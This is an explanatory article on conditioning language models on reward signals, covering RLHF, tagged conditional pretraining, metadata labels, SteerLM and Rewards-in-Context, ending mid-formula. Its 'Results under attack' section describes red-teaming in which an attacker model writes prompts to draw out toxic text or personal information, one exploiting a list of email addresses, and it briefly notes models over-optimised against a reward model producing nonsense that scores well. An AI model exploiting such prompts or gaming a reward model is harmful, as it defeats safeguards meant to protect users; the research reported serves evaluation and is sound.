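# Conditioning language models on several reward signals: does control learned in pretraining carry over to fine-tuning?

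## What does it mean to condition a language model on rewards?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and writes by sampling from them. Conditioning it on rewards means attaching ratings to its training text, such as a score for politeness or helpfulness, so that a user can later put the desired rating in the prompt and get text to match. The rating is an input, like a topic or a language. The more common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), instead trains the model to maximise the rating.

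### From next-token prediction to RLHF

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text x made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the model's probability is

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar reads "given". The training loss adds up the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next. A token to which it gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token to which it gave one in a hundred adds 4.6. Training adjusts the network to lower this sum over an enormous corpus.

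Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues documents. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with rambling text about state governors, a gambling law and the calendar. A model with further training answered in two sentences and stopped.

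That further training is called post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which keeps the next-token loss but applies it to chosen examples of good answers. RLHF comes next. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the recipe that became standard in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, using OpenAI's GPT-3 as the base model. They first fine-tuned it on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Then they had people rank alternative answers to 33,000 prompts and trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, they had the language model answer 31,000 prompts and updated it to raise the scores the reward model gave its answers.

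A reward model assigns a number to a text. The usual kind learns from pairs of answers and converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of preference, and a lead of two points to 88%. As Lambert points out, only the differences matter, so adding ten to every score would change no prediction. For conditioning, a raw score of 4 from such a model therefore means little without the distribution of scores for other texts. A toxicity classifier doesn't have this problem if it outputs the probability that a sentence is toxic.

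Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the objective of the reinforcement learning step as

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the model in training, x is a text sampled from it, and r(x) is the reward for that text. E is the average over many samples, so the first term is the average reward. The model π₀ is a frozen copy of π from before this step, usually the SFT model. KL(π, π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from that copy. It is the average, over texts sampled from π, of log π(x) − log π₀(x). It equals zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and it becomes large when π often produces text that is very unlikely under π₀. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π₀, so a smaller β lets the model move further to increase the reward.

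Without the penalty, the best policy would be to produce the single highest-scoring text every time. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse would happen even with a perfect reward function, because variety does not raise the average reward. In practice reward models are also imperfect, and a language model optimised hard against one can produce repetitive or nonsensical text that scores well. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use the penalty.

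With the penalty in place, the optimum has a simple form. The ideal model gives each text the probability

q(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives a curt answer 90% of the time and a kind answer 10% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 1. At β = 1 the kind answer rises to 23%. At β = 0.25 it rises to 86%, and as β approaches zero the curt answer disappears. Whoever trains the model settles the reward and the value of β beforehand, and every user then gets the same compromise.

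### Conditional training

Conditional training leaves that choice open until run time. It uses the ordinary next-token loss and changes only the text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applies it from the start of pretraining. In that version, a reward function scores each segment of a document (a sentence, or a line in the case of code). Segments that reach a threshold get a "good" tag in front of them, and the rest get a "bad" tag.

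For a made-up document of three sentences, a classifier estimates the probability that each sentence is toxic. Each sentence's reward is minus that probability, and the threshold is −0.01.

| Sentence | Reward | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| The council met on Tuesday to discuss the new bus route. | −0.001 | good |
| Anyone who opposes it is a brainless idiot. | −0.98 | bad |
| The vote takes place next week. | −0.001 | good |

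The model then trains on the document with its tags in place: "GOOD The council met on Tuesday to discuss the new bus route. BAD Anyone who opposes it is a brainless idiot. GOOD The vote takes place next week." Each tag comes before its sentence because the model predicts text from left to right, so only earlier text can influence a prediction. After training, a developer who wants a civil continuation can prompt the model with "GOOD Residents who dislike the plan".

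The insult stays in the training data. Filtering would have removed it or the whole document, along with whatever the model could have learned from it about language and the world. The size of the tagged unit also matters. The three sentences average about −0.33, so a single tag for the document would have marked two harmless sentences as bad. Korbak and colleagues report that tagging segments worked substantially better than tagging whole documents.

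A model can also be given the score itself instead of one of two tags, which avoids rounding every score to good or bad. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks*, a forum post that introduces software for this purpose, describes how to do this. A learned linear function turns the score into a list of numbers of the same length as the list that represents a token, and the model receives this list as one more item in the prompt. The post leaves open whether this makes training more efficient. With this method, a user can also request a score higher than any in the training data.

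### Why a tag changes the output

Bayes' rule shows what the tag does. The probability that a text and a tag occur together can be split in two ways, as p(tag) · p(text | tag) or as p(text) · p(tag | text). Setting the two equal and dividing by p(tag) gives

p(text | tag) = p(text) · p(tag | text) / p(tag)

For a given tag, p(tag) is the same for every text, so p(text | tag) is proportional to p(text) times p(tag | text). Conditioning on a tag therefore scales the probability the model would have learned for each text without tags by how likely the text is to have that tag. The formula has the same form as the optimum of RLHF above, with p(tag | text) replacing exp(r(x)/β).

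Suppose the corpus contains 1,000 continuations of one opening, of which 700 are neutral, 200 are kind and 100 are insults. The classifier marks 690 of the neutral ones, all 200 of the kind ones and, by mistake, 10 of the insults as good. An ordinary model that has learned this corpus well will produce an insult 10% of the time. After the good tag, the rate is 1.1% (10 of 900), and after the bad tag it is 90% (90 of 100). The good tag hardly changes the balance between kind and neutral text. The method is attractive because the tag removes what the classifier marks as bad and leaves most other things as they were.

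In the same example, all the insults that remain after the good tag come from the classifier's errors, and more training on the same labels would not remove them. The tag also cannot raise the probability of text that has zero probability under the corpus, because the rule multiplies by that probability. If a score never occurred in training, its p(tag) is zero and the rule is undefined, so the network's output depends on how it extrapolates.

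The same rule applies to several rewards, but there is less data for each combination of tags. If separate reward models score each text, the text's probability given all its tags is proportional to p(text) times its fit to each tag. Five rewards on a five-point scale make 3,125 combinations, and some of them will be rare or absent in any corpus. To follow every combination, a model has to infer what the unfamiliar ones mean from the familiar ones. The Bayes argument assumes that the model has learned the tagged distribution well, which may not be true for rare combinations.

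### Where the idea came from

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text with "control codes" in front. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) puts the number of codes at around 50. Most named a source or a kind of text, such as Wikipedia, horror stories or legal advice, and came with the data, without extra labeling. The code for product reviews could be followed by a rating, an early case of conditioning on a score. Given a rating of 5.0, the model wrote a review praising a hair product, and given 1.0, it wrote a complaint about a flimsy phone case.

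The rating in that example is a score for the product, so a well-written one-star review still gets a 1.0, whereas a reward in the sense used here is a score for the text. Keskar and colleagues also combined codes that had never appeared together in training. For instance, they combined the code for a dieting forum with the one for English–German translation and got coherent bilingual text about losing weight. These were selected samples, reported without a success rate, but they suggested that a model could combine conditions it had learned separately.

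The idea appeared in the same year in reinforcement learning, which studies agents that act in an environment for reward. These agents normally learn to predict rewards and pick actions accordingly. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed making the reward an input instead. For any two moments in its history, the agent notes how much reward it collected between them. That amount becomes part of a command ("get this much reward in this much time"), and the actions it took become the correct output for that command. The agent then learns from these examples by ordinary supervised learning. A history of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million examples, including many from failures, because the actions in a poor run are correct outputs for a command to get little reward.

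This proposal allowed for several signals from the outset, since the desired reward could be a vector with separate entries for things like energy and pain. Schmidhuber also described commands for "more than this much" reward, which many more past episodes satisfy than commands for an exact amount. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that one sets the reward input to its maximum to get the best behaviour.

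Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, combined this approach with the architecture behind modern language models. They wrote each episode as a sequence of three repeating items: the total reward still to come, the state of the environment, and the action taken. They trained a GPT-style model to predict the actions. At run time, the user sets a target for the total reward, and the program subtracts each reward from the target as the agent receives it. In one demonstration, the training data were only random walks on a small network of points, with a reward of −1 for each step spent away from the goal. When conditioned on the highest possible total reward at each point, the model produced shortest paths. Conditioning can therefore yield a better result than the typical training example, provided the data contain the parts needed to construct it.

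On a set of simulated robot tasks where 100 stands for an expert, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for conservative Q-learning, a leading conventional method for learning from fixed data, and 46.4 for plain imitation. Its results on Atari games were more mixed, and on Qbert it scored 15 against conservative Q-learning's 104. Chen and colleagues also tried imitating only the best 10%, 25% or 40% of the data, with no reward input. Where data were plentiful, this could match or beat other methods, including the Decision Transformer. A user who will only ever ask for the maximum reward may therefore do about as well with filtering, although the right cut-off has to be found by trial and the trained model offers no way to request a different reward later.

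*Generalized Decision Transformer*, which *DT-JEPA* (2026) reviews, extends the condition from rewards to future states and other statistics of an episode. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users of the Decision Transformer generally request a return above the theoretical maximum to push the model towards better actions. Bayes' rule is undefined for such a request, so the practice is based on experience with these tasks.

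### Scores, weights and control

There are two quite different things one can ask for when several rewards are in play. Target-score conditioning states the scores that the answer should receive, such as helpfulness 4 and verbosity 1. Preference-weight conditioning states how much each reward matters, such as 70% helpfulness and 30% brevity, and leaves the scores to follow from what is possible. Suppose a model could give four answers to a question:

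| Answer | Helpfulness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 5 | 1 |
| Short explanation | 4 | 4 |
| One-line hint | 2 | 5 |
| Rambling hint | 2 | 2 |

With weights of 70% and 30%, the short explanation has the highest weighted score, at 4.0 against 3.8 for the full one. At 90% and 10%, the full explanation scores highest. The rambling hint never scores highest under any weighting, because the short explanation beats it on both rewards. The other three answers make up the Pareto front, the outcomes in which no reward can rise without another falling. Target scores, however, can specify the rambling hint (2 and 2) or an answer that doesn't exist (5 and 5).

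The effect of the weights also depends on the scale of each reward. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness and 20% on brevity, the full explanation scores higher in this table. If brevity were scored out of ten instead of five, with all its scores doubled, the short one would score higher. The same "80% helpfulness" setting may therefore have different effects in two systems.

Requests for target scores and requests for weightings need different training data. Anyone with a reward model can label an existing corpus with scores, but not with weightings, because a weighting describes a reader's preferences. Developers have to either convert the weights into target scores or generate answers under many weightings and reward each answer according to its weighting. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the second method. Its prompts begin with a weight for each reward, and the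 weights add up to one. The training also pulls the average rewards towards the weights themselves, so the weights act partly as targets.

He and colleagues also distinguish controllability from alignment. They use "alignment" to mean optimising towards one preference that is fixed at run time, and "controllability" to mean that behaviour changes systematically with the preference a user states. Useful control should also leave everything else unchanged. For example, a model would show poor control if a request for brevity made its answers ruder as well as shorter. A model can have either property without the other. An assistant that can only be polite is aligned with a preference for politeness but offers no control over it. A model that turns abusive whenever someone sets the bad tag is highly controllable but isn't aligned with that preference.

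A fixed preference always comes from particular people. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted GPT-3 mostly to the preferences of their hired labelers and themselves. Korbak and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 72% between annotators in that project. An average over people who disagree this often suits some of them badly, which is the main argument for letting users set the condition themselves.

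### Two senses of transfer

The question of whether this kind of control carries over from pretraining to fine-tuning can be read in more than one way. One reading is whether developers can add the conditioning by fine-tuning alone to a base model that has never seen a tag. Bayes' rule gives some reason for optimism, since the base model already has p(text) and only needs to learn what the tags mean. But the difference in scale between pretraining and fine-tuning raises some doubt. According to figures that Lambert cites, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, while pretraining the underlying model took 2.8 million. Post-training has grown since then, but it still starts from a model that has been trained at length to imitate good and bad text alike, without any tag to tell them apart.

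The question may instead be whether tags that a model learned in pretraining still work after SFT, RLHF and any fine-tuning its users add. The model may forget them, because later training data usually carry no tags, so nothing in the loss preserves their meaning, and because the text changes from documents to conversations. Good results on one question are weak evidence about the other. A model might learn a set of tags in a short round of fine-tuning and lose them just as fast in the next. Tags learned over the whole of pretraining might last even if no practical amount of fine-tuning could have taught them.

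## What happens when preference tags are present from the start of pretraining?

Tags that are present from the start of pretraining can make unwanted text much rarer, with little loss in most other abilities. The main evidence comes from 2023 experiments by Korbak and colleagues, who trained small models from random weights on tagged text. They compared these with models trained on the same ratings in other ways or without them. Tagging cut the average toxicity score of the output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Each model learned a single signal with two values, good and bad, so the experiments do not test control over several rewards at once.

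### One signal per model

All the models had the architecture of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. They trained on 3.32 billion tokens, which is about the amount that uses computing power most efficiently for a model of that size. Korbak and colleagues chose three tasks and trained separate models for each.

The toxicity task used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books and other text, and a classifier called Detoxify scored each sentence. The personal information task drew on the same collection. Its reward was minus the number of names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar items that a program detected per character. The third task used Python code from GitHub, and its reward was minus the number of violations of PEP 8, Python's official style guide, per character.

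To test a model, they sampled 4,096 short texts from it using only the good tag as the prompt, and scored them with the tool that had labelled the training data. This measures how well the model learned the labels, but it can't reveal errors in them. If Detoxify missed an insult in the training data, it would probably miss a similar one in the test.

The study also measured general ability by sampling texts from GPT-3, a far larger model, and using them to calculate the KL divergence between GPT-3 and the small model. A low value means the small model assigns high probability to GPT-3's texts. The measure favours models trained in the same way as GPT-3, so it may overstate how much general ability is lost when a method deliberately changes what a model writes.

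### Other ways to use the same ratings

Standard pretraining raises log p(s) for every segment s, where p(s) is the probability of a sentence or line given the text before it. The other methods change this quantity according to the segment's reward R:

| Method | What training maximises |
|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | log p(s) |
| Conditional training | log p(tag, s) |
| Filtering | log p(s) if the document's average reward is above a threshold, otherwise nothing |
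| Unlikelihood training | log p(s) if R is above a threshold, otherwise α times the sum of log(1 − p(token)) |
| Reward-weighted regression | exp(R/β) · log p(s) |
| Advantage-weighted regression | exp((R − V)/β) · log p(s), where V is the model's own prediction of R |

Filtering drops whole documents, so Korbak and colleagues repeated the remaining ones to keep the number of training tokens equal. Unlikelihood training makes bad segments less likely by maximizing log(1 − p), which rises as a token's probability p falls. It applies to every token in the segment, so it penalizes the harmless words in an insulting sentence along with the insult.

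The two regression methods come from reinforcement learning and make the model imitate high-reward text more strongly than low-reward text. In the toxicity experiment, β was 1 and the reward ran from −1 to 0. Under reward-weighted regression, a sentence with a toxicity of 0.98 therefore counted 38% as much as a harmless one (exp(−0.98) ≈ 0.38). The advantage-weighted version compares the reward with the model's prediction of it, so a sentence counts for more when its reward is higher than predicted. Both methods reduced unwanted text only slightly and made the models considerably less capable by the GPT-3 measure.

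### Results without an attacker

Of the five alternatives, only conditional training was on the Pareto front between low scores and low divergence from GPT-3 in all three tasks. On toxicity, it beat the other four on both measures. Its scores were still falling when training ended, which suggests that more tagged data would have lowered them further.

Filtering was the strongest alternative to the tags, and it produced better Python style than they did. But it moved the model further from GPT-3 than any other method on Python and personal information. Some of this shift may come from repeated documents, since filtering left a smaller amount of distinct text to train on.

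Other tests of ability gave mixed results. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the tagged models were slightly more accurate than the standard ones. Korbak and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. In the toxicity experiment, the standard model averaged 72.1 and the tagged one 71.4; in the personal information experiment, they averaged 72.1 and 72.5. A model fine-tuned from random weights averaged 53.4, so the tagged models had learned from the whole corpus, including the text marked bad.

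The tags concerned code layout, but they did more harm to the model's ability to write working code. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, the tagged model did worse than the standard one, while filtering and both regression methods matched or beat the tagged model. When each model had 100 attempts at every problem, only filtering caught up with standard training.

The tagged models also used a narrower range of words across samples, although they didn't repeat themselves much more within a sample. A small loss of diversity is hard to avoid, because the good tag is meant to elicit only part of what the corpus contains.

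### Results under attack

People who want bad output can write prompts that invite it. Korbak and colleagues used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, to simulate such people. In each of ten rounds, they showed it four earlier prompts, chosen mostly from those that had worked best, and asked it to write more. They then had the model under attack respond to each prompt 512 times and scored the responses.

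On toxicity and personal information, the tagged models' average score after ten rounds of attacks was up to ten times lower than that of the standard models. Unlikelihood training resisted the attacks best of all the methods on toxicity and worst on personal information. The attacks kept raising every method's average score from round to round, with no clear plateau by the tenth.

The averages also hide some bad cases. These are the scores for the single most effective prompt that the attacker found against each model:

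| Task | Standard model | Tagged model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal information | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Python style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

On two of the three tasks, the worst prompt did more damage to the tagged model. The Python comparison is unreliable because the score covers the prompt as well as the response, and the prompt was itself a badly formatted line of ten assignments. The prompt that drew out personal information was a list of five email addresses with numbered names. In training, a sentence counted as bad if the detector found any personal information in it, so the good tag would almost never have come before such a list. When the attack put the two together, the model seems to have followed the list rather than the tag it contradicted.

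### How to place the tags

When each sentence in the training data has its own tag, the model learns to produce a tag before each new sentence, so after one good sentence it may generate a bad tag and then text to match. For toxicity and personal information, Korbak and colleagues set the probability of both tags to zero during generation. For code, they blocked only the bad tag, let the model write a good tag before each line, and removed these tags afterwards.

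A stricter threshold for the good tag makes the good examples cleaner but leaves fewer of them. The researchers tried several thresholds and kept the one that gave the best combination of low scores and closeness to GPT-3. For toxicity, a sentence counted as good only if the classifier estimated its probability of being toxic at below about 0.06%. Only around 5% of sentences passed, so most of those tagged bad were harmless. The good tag therefore went only to the safest text, which may help explain the narrower vocabulary. For the other two tasks, a single detected item or style violation was enough to make a segment bad.

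They also left a random 1% of segments untagged, which brought the models slightly closer to GPT-3 and barely affected the scores. They attribute this to GPT-3's text having no tags, which makes it unlike the training data of a model that has seen only tagged text. They also found that adding the tags late in training was less effective.

### Toxicity tags in larger models

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA tried the same idea at about the same time in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), using models with up to 8.3 billion parameters. They split their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. They put a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." in front of most samples that scored below 0.1, and a similar sentence labelling the sample as toxic in front of most that scored 0.5 or above. They left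 about 65% of the corpus unchanged.

They then gave each model about 100,000 opening phrases and counted how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. With the non-toxic instruction before the phrase, this happened 61% less often than with a standard model, averaged over four smaller models. The reduction was 69.5% for the largest model, which had 8.3 billion parameters. Most of the effect disappeared without the instruction, which suggests that the models had learned to respond to it and had not simply become less toxic overall.

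Filtering reduced toxicity by only 17% in the smaller models. Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced the samples they removed with new non-toxic ones, and the resulting models were as good as standard models at general language tasks and slightly better at recognising offensive text. When they removed whole documents without replacing them, the ability to recognise offensive text fell by 8%. The case for tagging over filtering therefore depends partly on how much clean text is available to replace what is filtered out.

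One of their smaller tests is relevant to whether a model can follow exact scores. They labelled text either with one of two values, "toxicity: 0.1" or "toxicity: 0.5", or with the classifier's score to two decimal places. In their smallest model, the two-value labels cut the rate of toxic continuations by 36%, while the exact scores cut it by only 7%. As with combinations of several tags, the reason may be that the model sees fewer examples of each label.

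Google used toxicity tags in PaLM 2, its main language model of 2023. According to Korbak and colleagues, Google got good results even though only a fraction of the pretraining data was tagged. PaLM 2 is the best-known large commercial model to use this technique, but Google disclosed little about how it did so. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training corpus, notes that Google's report omits the toxicity threshold and the unit of text that was scored, and gives too few details about the control tokens for anyone to reproduce the method.

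The term "conditional pretraining" can also mislead. In *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, Rallio (2023) proposed starting every training example with a list of descriptive tags and a short synopsis. The models released with that proposal were existing base models trained further on tagged text, so they provide no evidence about using tags from the start of pretraining.

### Labels for source, topic and quality

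Tagging documents by toxicity requires a classifier, but web pages already come with an address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training, then used plain documents for the last 10%. The loss excluded the domain name, so the model learned to use it without having to predict it. The main purpose was efficiency, and a model with 1.6 billion parameters reached the same average benchmark score on 160 billion tokens as a standard model did on 240 billion.

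The addresses could also steer the model. On a test of common knowledge, it answered 54.7% of questions correctly with no address, 60.9% with a trivia website's address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The Wikipedia address made its output less toxic. Gao and colleagues also invented an address for each benchmark, such as factquizmaster.com, and using these raised the average score from 56.7 to 57.2. The same addresses made almost no difference to a standard model.

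These benefits seem to have different causes. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the model did just as well on benchmarks, so a label only has to group related documents together to speed up learning. An invented address, however, works only if the model has learned what the words in it mean, which it can't do from random strings. Faster training is therefore not evidence of better control.

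Training had to end with documents that had no address. A model that saw an address on every document averaged 50.3 when tested without one, well below the 55.7 from standard training. Korbak and colleagues saw a much milder form of this problem, perhaps because they tested their models with the tag in place.

A direct comparison of labels by Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that the best labels for speed were not the best for steering. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, with a full address, a quality score or a topic and format in front of most documents. Only the address sped up training. To test steering, they used a technique called classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the effect of a label. At each step, the program computes the model's raw score for every possible next token twice,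 with and without the label, and combines the two:

score = score without label + γ · (score with label − score without label)

At γ = 1 this is ordinary conditioning, and a larger γ gives the label more influence. In terms of Bayes' rule, it amounts to raising p(tag | text) to the power γ. Fan and colleagues mostly used 1.5. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate continuations of 50 openings on health and 50 on history from 1 to 10 for qualities such as coherence and correctness. "Ordinary" here means a model that trained without labels but received the same label in its prompt:

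| Label in the prompt | Health, ordinary | Health, trained with label | History, ordinary | History, trained with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and format | 7.66 | 9.07 | 6.04 | 7.15 |
| Web address | 8.12 | 8.70 | 6.45 | 6.73 |
| Quality score of 5 | 8.09 | 8.69 | 7.04 | 6.45 |

Topic and format labels helped most. The quality score, the label closest to a reward, was less reliable, and on history the model trained with it did worse than the ordinary model. The dataset's creators had already removed all documents with a quality score below 3, so the model never saw low-scoring examples, which may partly explain the weaker results.

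Strong steering could also make an answer false. Given a label for a personal blog about fashion, with γ set to 4, a model followed the label's topic but wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry".

Pretraining with two kinds of label worked no better than pretraining with one. On nine benchmarks, the model with addresses averaged 47.8 and the standard model 46.7, but the model with both addresses and quality scores averaged 46.1. Fan and colleagues suggest that the labels gave conflicting signals. In *Beyond URLs*, a later study with finer quality scores, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that these scores sped up training about as much as addresses did, and that using both brought no extra gain by the end of training. Both results concern benchmark scores, and neither study tested whether a user could change one label while holding the other fixed,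 which is what control over several rewards requires.

The gains in efficiency are less certain than the first results suggested. Fan and colleagues also tried the method with plain documents at the end and could not reproduce its advantage, though they used a different corpus and different tests. Their own models with addresses did better only when the prompt contained several worked examples. Experiments on artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) suggest that this may be because a model that usually gets a label has less practice at working out the kind of text from a few words. Developers of large models have still adopted such labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model whose developers put the type, language, domain and source in front of each training example to make learning more efficient.

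### Hundreds of signals in a separate channel

In all these methods the tag is part of the text, so other text can outweigh it, as the list of email addresses seems to have done. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, tried to prevent this by giving the labels their own input. They start from the case of a model that has no labels and has to guess the type of text f from the context:

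p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context)

The sum runs over all types f. Whoever writes the context influences the model's guess p(f | context), so a few sentences in the style of an internet forum can make the model write in that style. A model that receives f as an input doesn't need to guess it.

Their model, MANCELLE-3B, receives its labels through a second network, the encoder. The part that writes text can read the encoder's output but can't change it. The labels come from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. Castillo and colleagues applied one to Google's Gemma 3 and grouped the useful features into 844 signals. For each short segment of the corpus, the encoder received a list of some signals that were present and some that were absent. They also joined pieces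 of different documents together, which made the preceding text less useful for predicting what came next and so encouraged the model to rely on the labels.

The fairest test of this design compared two smaller models, one with the separate channel and one ordinary. Each had about 400 million parameters, and both were trained on the same data with the same recipe. After pretraining and some supervised fine-tuning, Castillo and colleagues steered both models towards 50 concepts, one at a time, while attackers added text to the prompt to suppress the concept. Another language model rated how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. The model with the channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50, depending on the attack. The ordinary model scored at most 0.83, even with the steering method that best withstood the attacks. Since both models had gone through the same stages, the difference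 must come from the channel and the labelled pretraining together, and the test can't separate their effects.

The larger model did somewhat worse than a comparable older one on most standard benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 35.0%, against 38.6% for the older model. Castillo and colleagues attribute this to repeating their data nearly ten times, which they did to reduce labelling. Labelling took 5–10% of their computing budget, and they estimate that labelling enough text to avoid the repetition would have taken about half as much compute as pretraining. For a single signal, Korbak and colleagues had expected labelling to take little compute, because a small classifier can do it.

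## Can supervised fine-tuning teach an existing model to follow several target scores?

Supervised fine-tuning can teach an existing model to follow several target scores in the prompt, up to a point. Base models that had never seen a score in pretraining have learned to do this in as little as 54 GPU hours of fine-tuning. Requesting a higher score generally produces a higher-scoring output, but the output often falls well short of the request. Other qualities also change along with the one requested, and control is weakest for combinations of scores that are rare in the training data.

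### SteerLM

The best-known early method comes from NVIDIA. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, started from two base models, one of NVIDIA's own with 43 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion. For ratings they used Open Assistant, a public dataset of 48,800 conversations in which people had rated the answers. They chose seven attributes (quality, helpfulness, humor, creativity, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness) and put each on a scale from 0 to 9. The training has four steps:

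1. **Train an attribute predictor.** A copy of the base model reads a prompt and an answer and learns to write out the ratings as text, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".
2. **Label the data.** The predictor rates the Open Assistant answers afresh. It also rates 348,600 conversations from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that has no ratings of this kind.
3. **Fine-tune on the labelled answers.** Another copy of the base model reads the prompt x and the ratings v, then learns to predict the answer y. The loss is −Σ log p(yₜ | v, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), so it counts only the tokens of the answer.
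4. **Generate and relabel.** The researchers take combinations of ratings from the data in which quality is 9 and request them from the new model. The predictor rates the answers, and the model trains on them with the ratings they actually received.

As in Schmidhuber's proposal, relabelling turns failed answers into usable training examples. If the model is asked for a humor score of 9 and its answer rates 4, that answer becomes an example of a 4.

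Dong and colleagues tested the models on 80 prompts, with GPT-4 scoring the answers against those of ChatGPT 3.5. When they fine-tuned the larger model on all of Open Assistant without ratings, it reached 79.7% of ChatGPT's score. Adding the human ratings raised this to 96.2%, by far the largest gain. Fine-tuning on just 3,400 answers with the top quality rating did slightly better, at 98.1%, which fits the earlier finding that filtering can be enough for a user who always wants the maximum score. Replacing the human ratings with the predictor's raised the figure to 102.7%, perhaps because individual raters apply different standards and the predictor evens them out. Adding more data raised it to 103.7%, and generating and relabelling answers raised it to 104.2%.

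Twelve human judges also preferred the larger SteerLM model to ChatGPT 3.5, with an estimated win rate of 59%, although the confidence intervals of the two models' ratings overlapped. SteerLM's answers were about 60% longer than ChatGPT's, and GPT-4 tends to favor long answers. Because all these tests used a single setting, with 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for everything else, they provide evidence that the answers were good but little evidence about whether a user could control them.

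The evidence on control is much thinner. Dong and colleagues took 100 opening messages from conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers, and varied the requested toxicity:

| Requested toxicity (0–9) | Measured toxicity (0–1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

Toxicity, as measured by Perspective API, rose at every step of the control, but by only 0.04 in total on the classifier's scale, and more than half of that rise came from the step from 0 to 3. Humor changed more abruptly. When asked for a joke, the model told one at humor 9 but replied that it didn't know any at 6 or below, so a moderate setting did not produce a moderately funny assistant. Dong and colleagues did not measure whether changing one attribute also changed the others.

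NVIDIA later applied the method to Llama 2 70B in *HelpSteer* (2023), leaving out the fourth step because it had brought little benefit. *HelpSteer2* (2024) pointed out that the original training never checks whether the model's own answers have the requested attributes. Its revised method, SteerLM 2.0, draws several answers from the trained model for each request. It then uses Bayes' rule and a reward model to calculate how probable each answer should be under the requested ratings, and trains the model towards those probabilities.

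An independent version of SteerLM in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) did badly, drifting far from the SFT model and producing text with very high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. This is weak evidence against SteerLM itself, because the version differed from the original in important ways, including where the training answers came from. The approach is still a common baseline, and Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model in this style to compare with their own.

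### Rewards-in-Context

SteerLM leaves users to pick sensible scores. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that would give the best available compromise for any weighting of the rewards. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF after scoring the dataset's answers with existing reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor. They rescaled each reward to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then added each answer's scores to the end of its training prompt, to one decimal place, for example "harmless 0.8, helpful −1.2".

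Few answers in the dataset scored high on both harmlessness and helpfulness, so Yang and colleagues added a stage in which the model generated more of them. For 20,000 prompts, they requested a random value for one reward and the maximum for the others. They scored the answers, discarded those that fell below the 70th percentile on every reward, and fine-tuned the model on the rest with their true scores. Adding the new answers improved the results, but discarding the weak ones helped only slightly. Even without this stage, the model could produce a considerable range of trade-offs between the rewards.

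### From weights to target scores

The user gives Rewards-in-Context a weight wᵢ for each reward, and the weights add up to one. A formula turns the weights into target scores. Let zᵢ be the target for reward i on a scale where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. The simplest formula is zᵢ = wᵢ, but a user who cares equally about two rewards would then request only 0.5 on each, even if the model could score higher.

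Yang and colleagues instead treat the choice as an optimization problem. In its simplest form, the aim is to

maximize Σ wᵢ · zᵢ, subject to Σ zᵢᵖ ≤ 1

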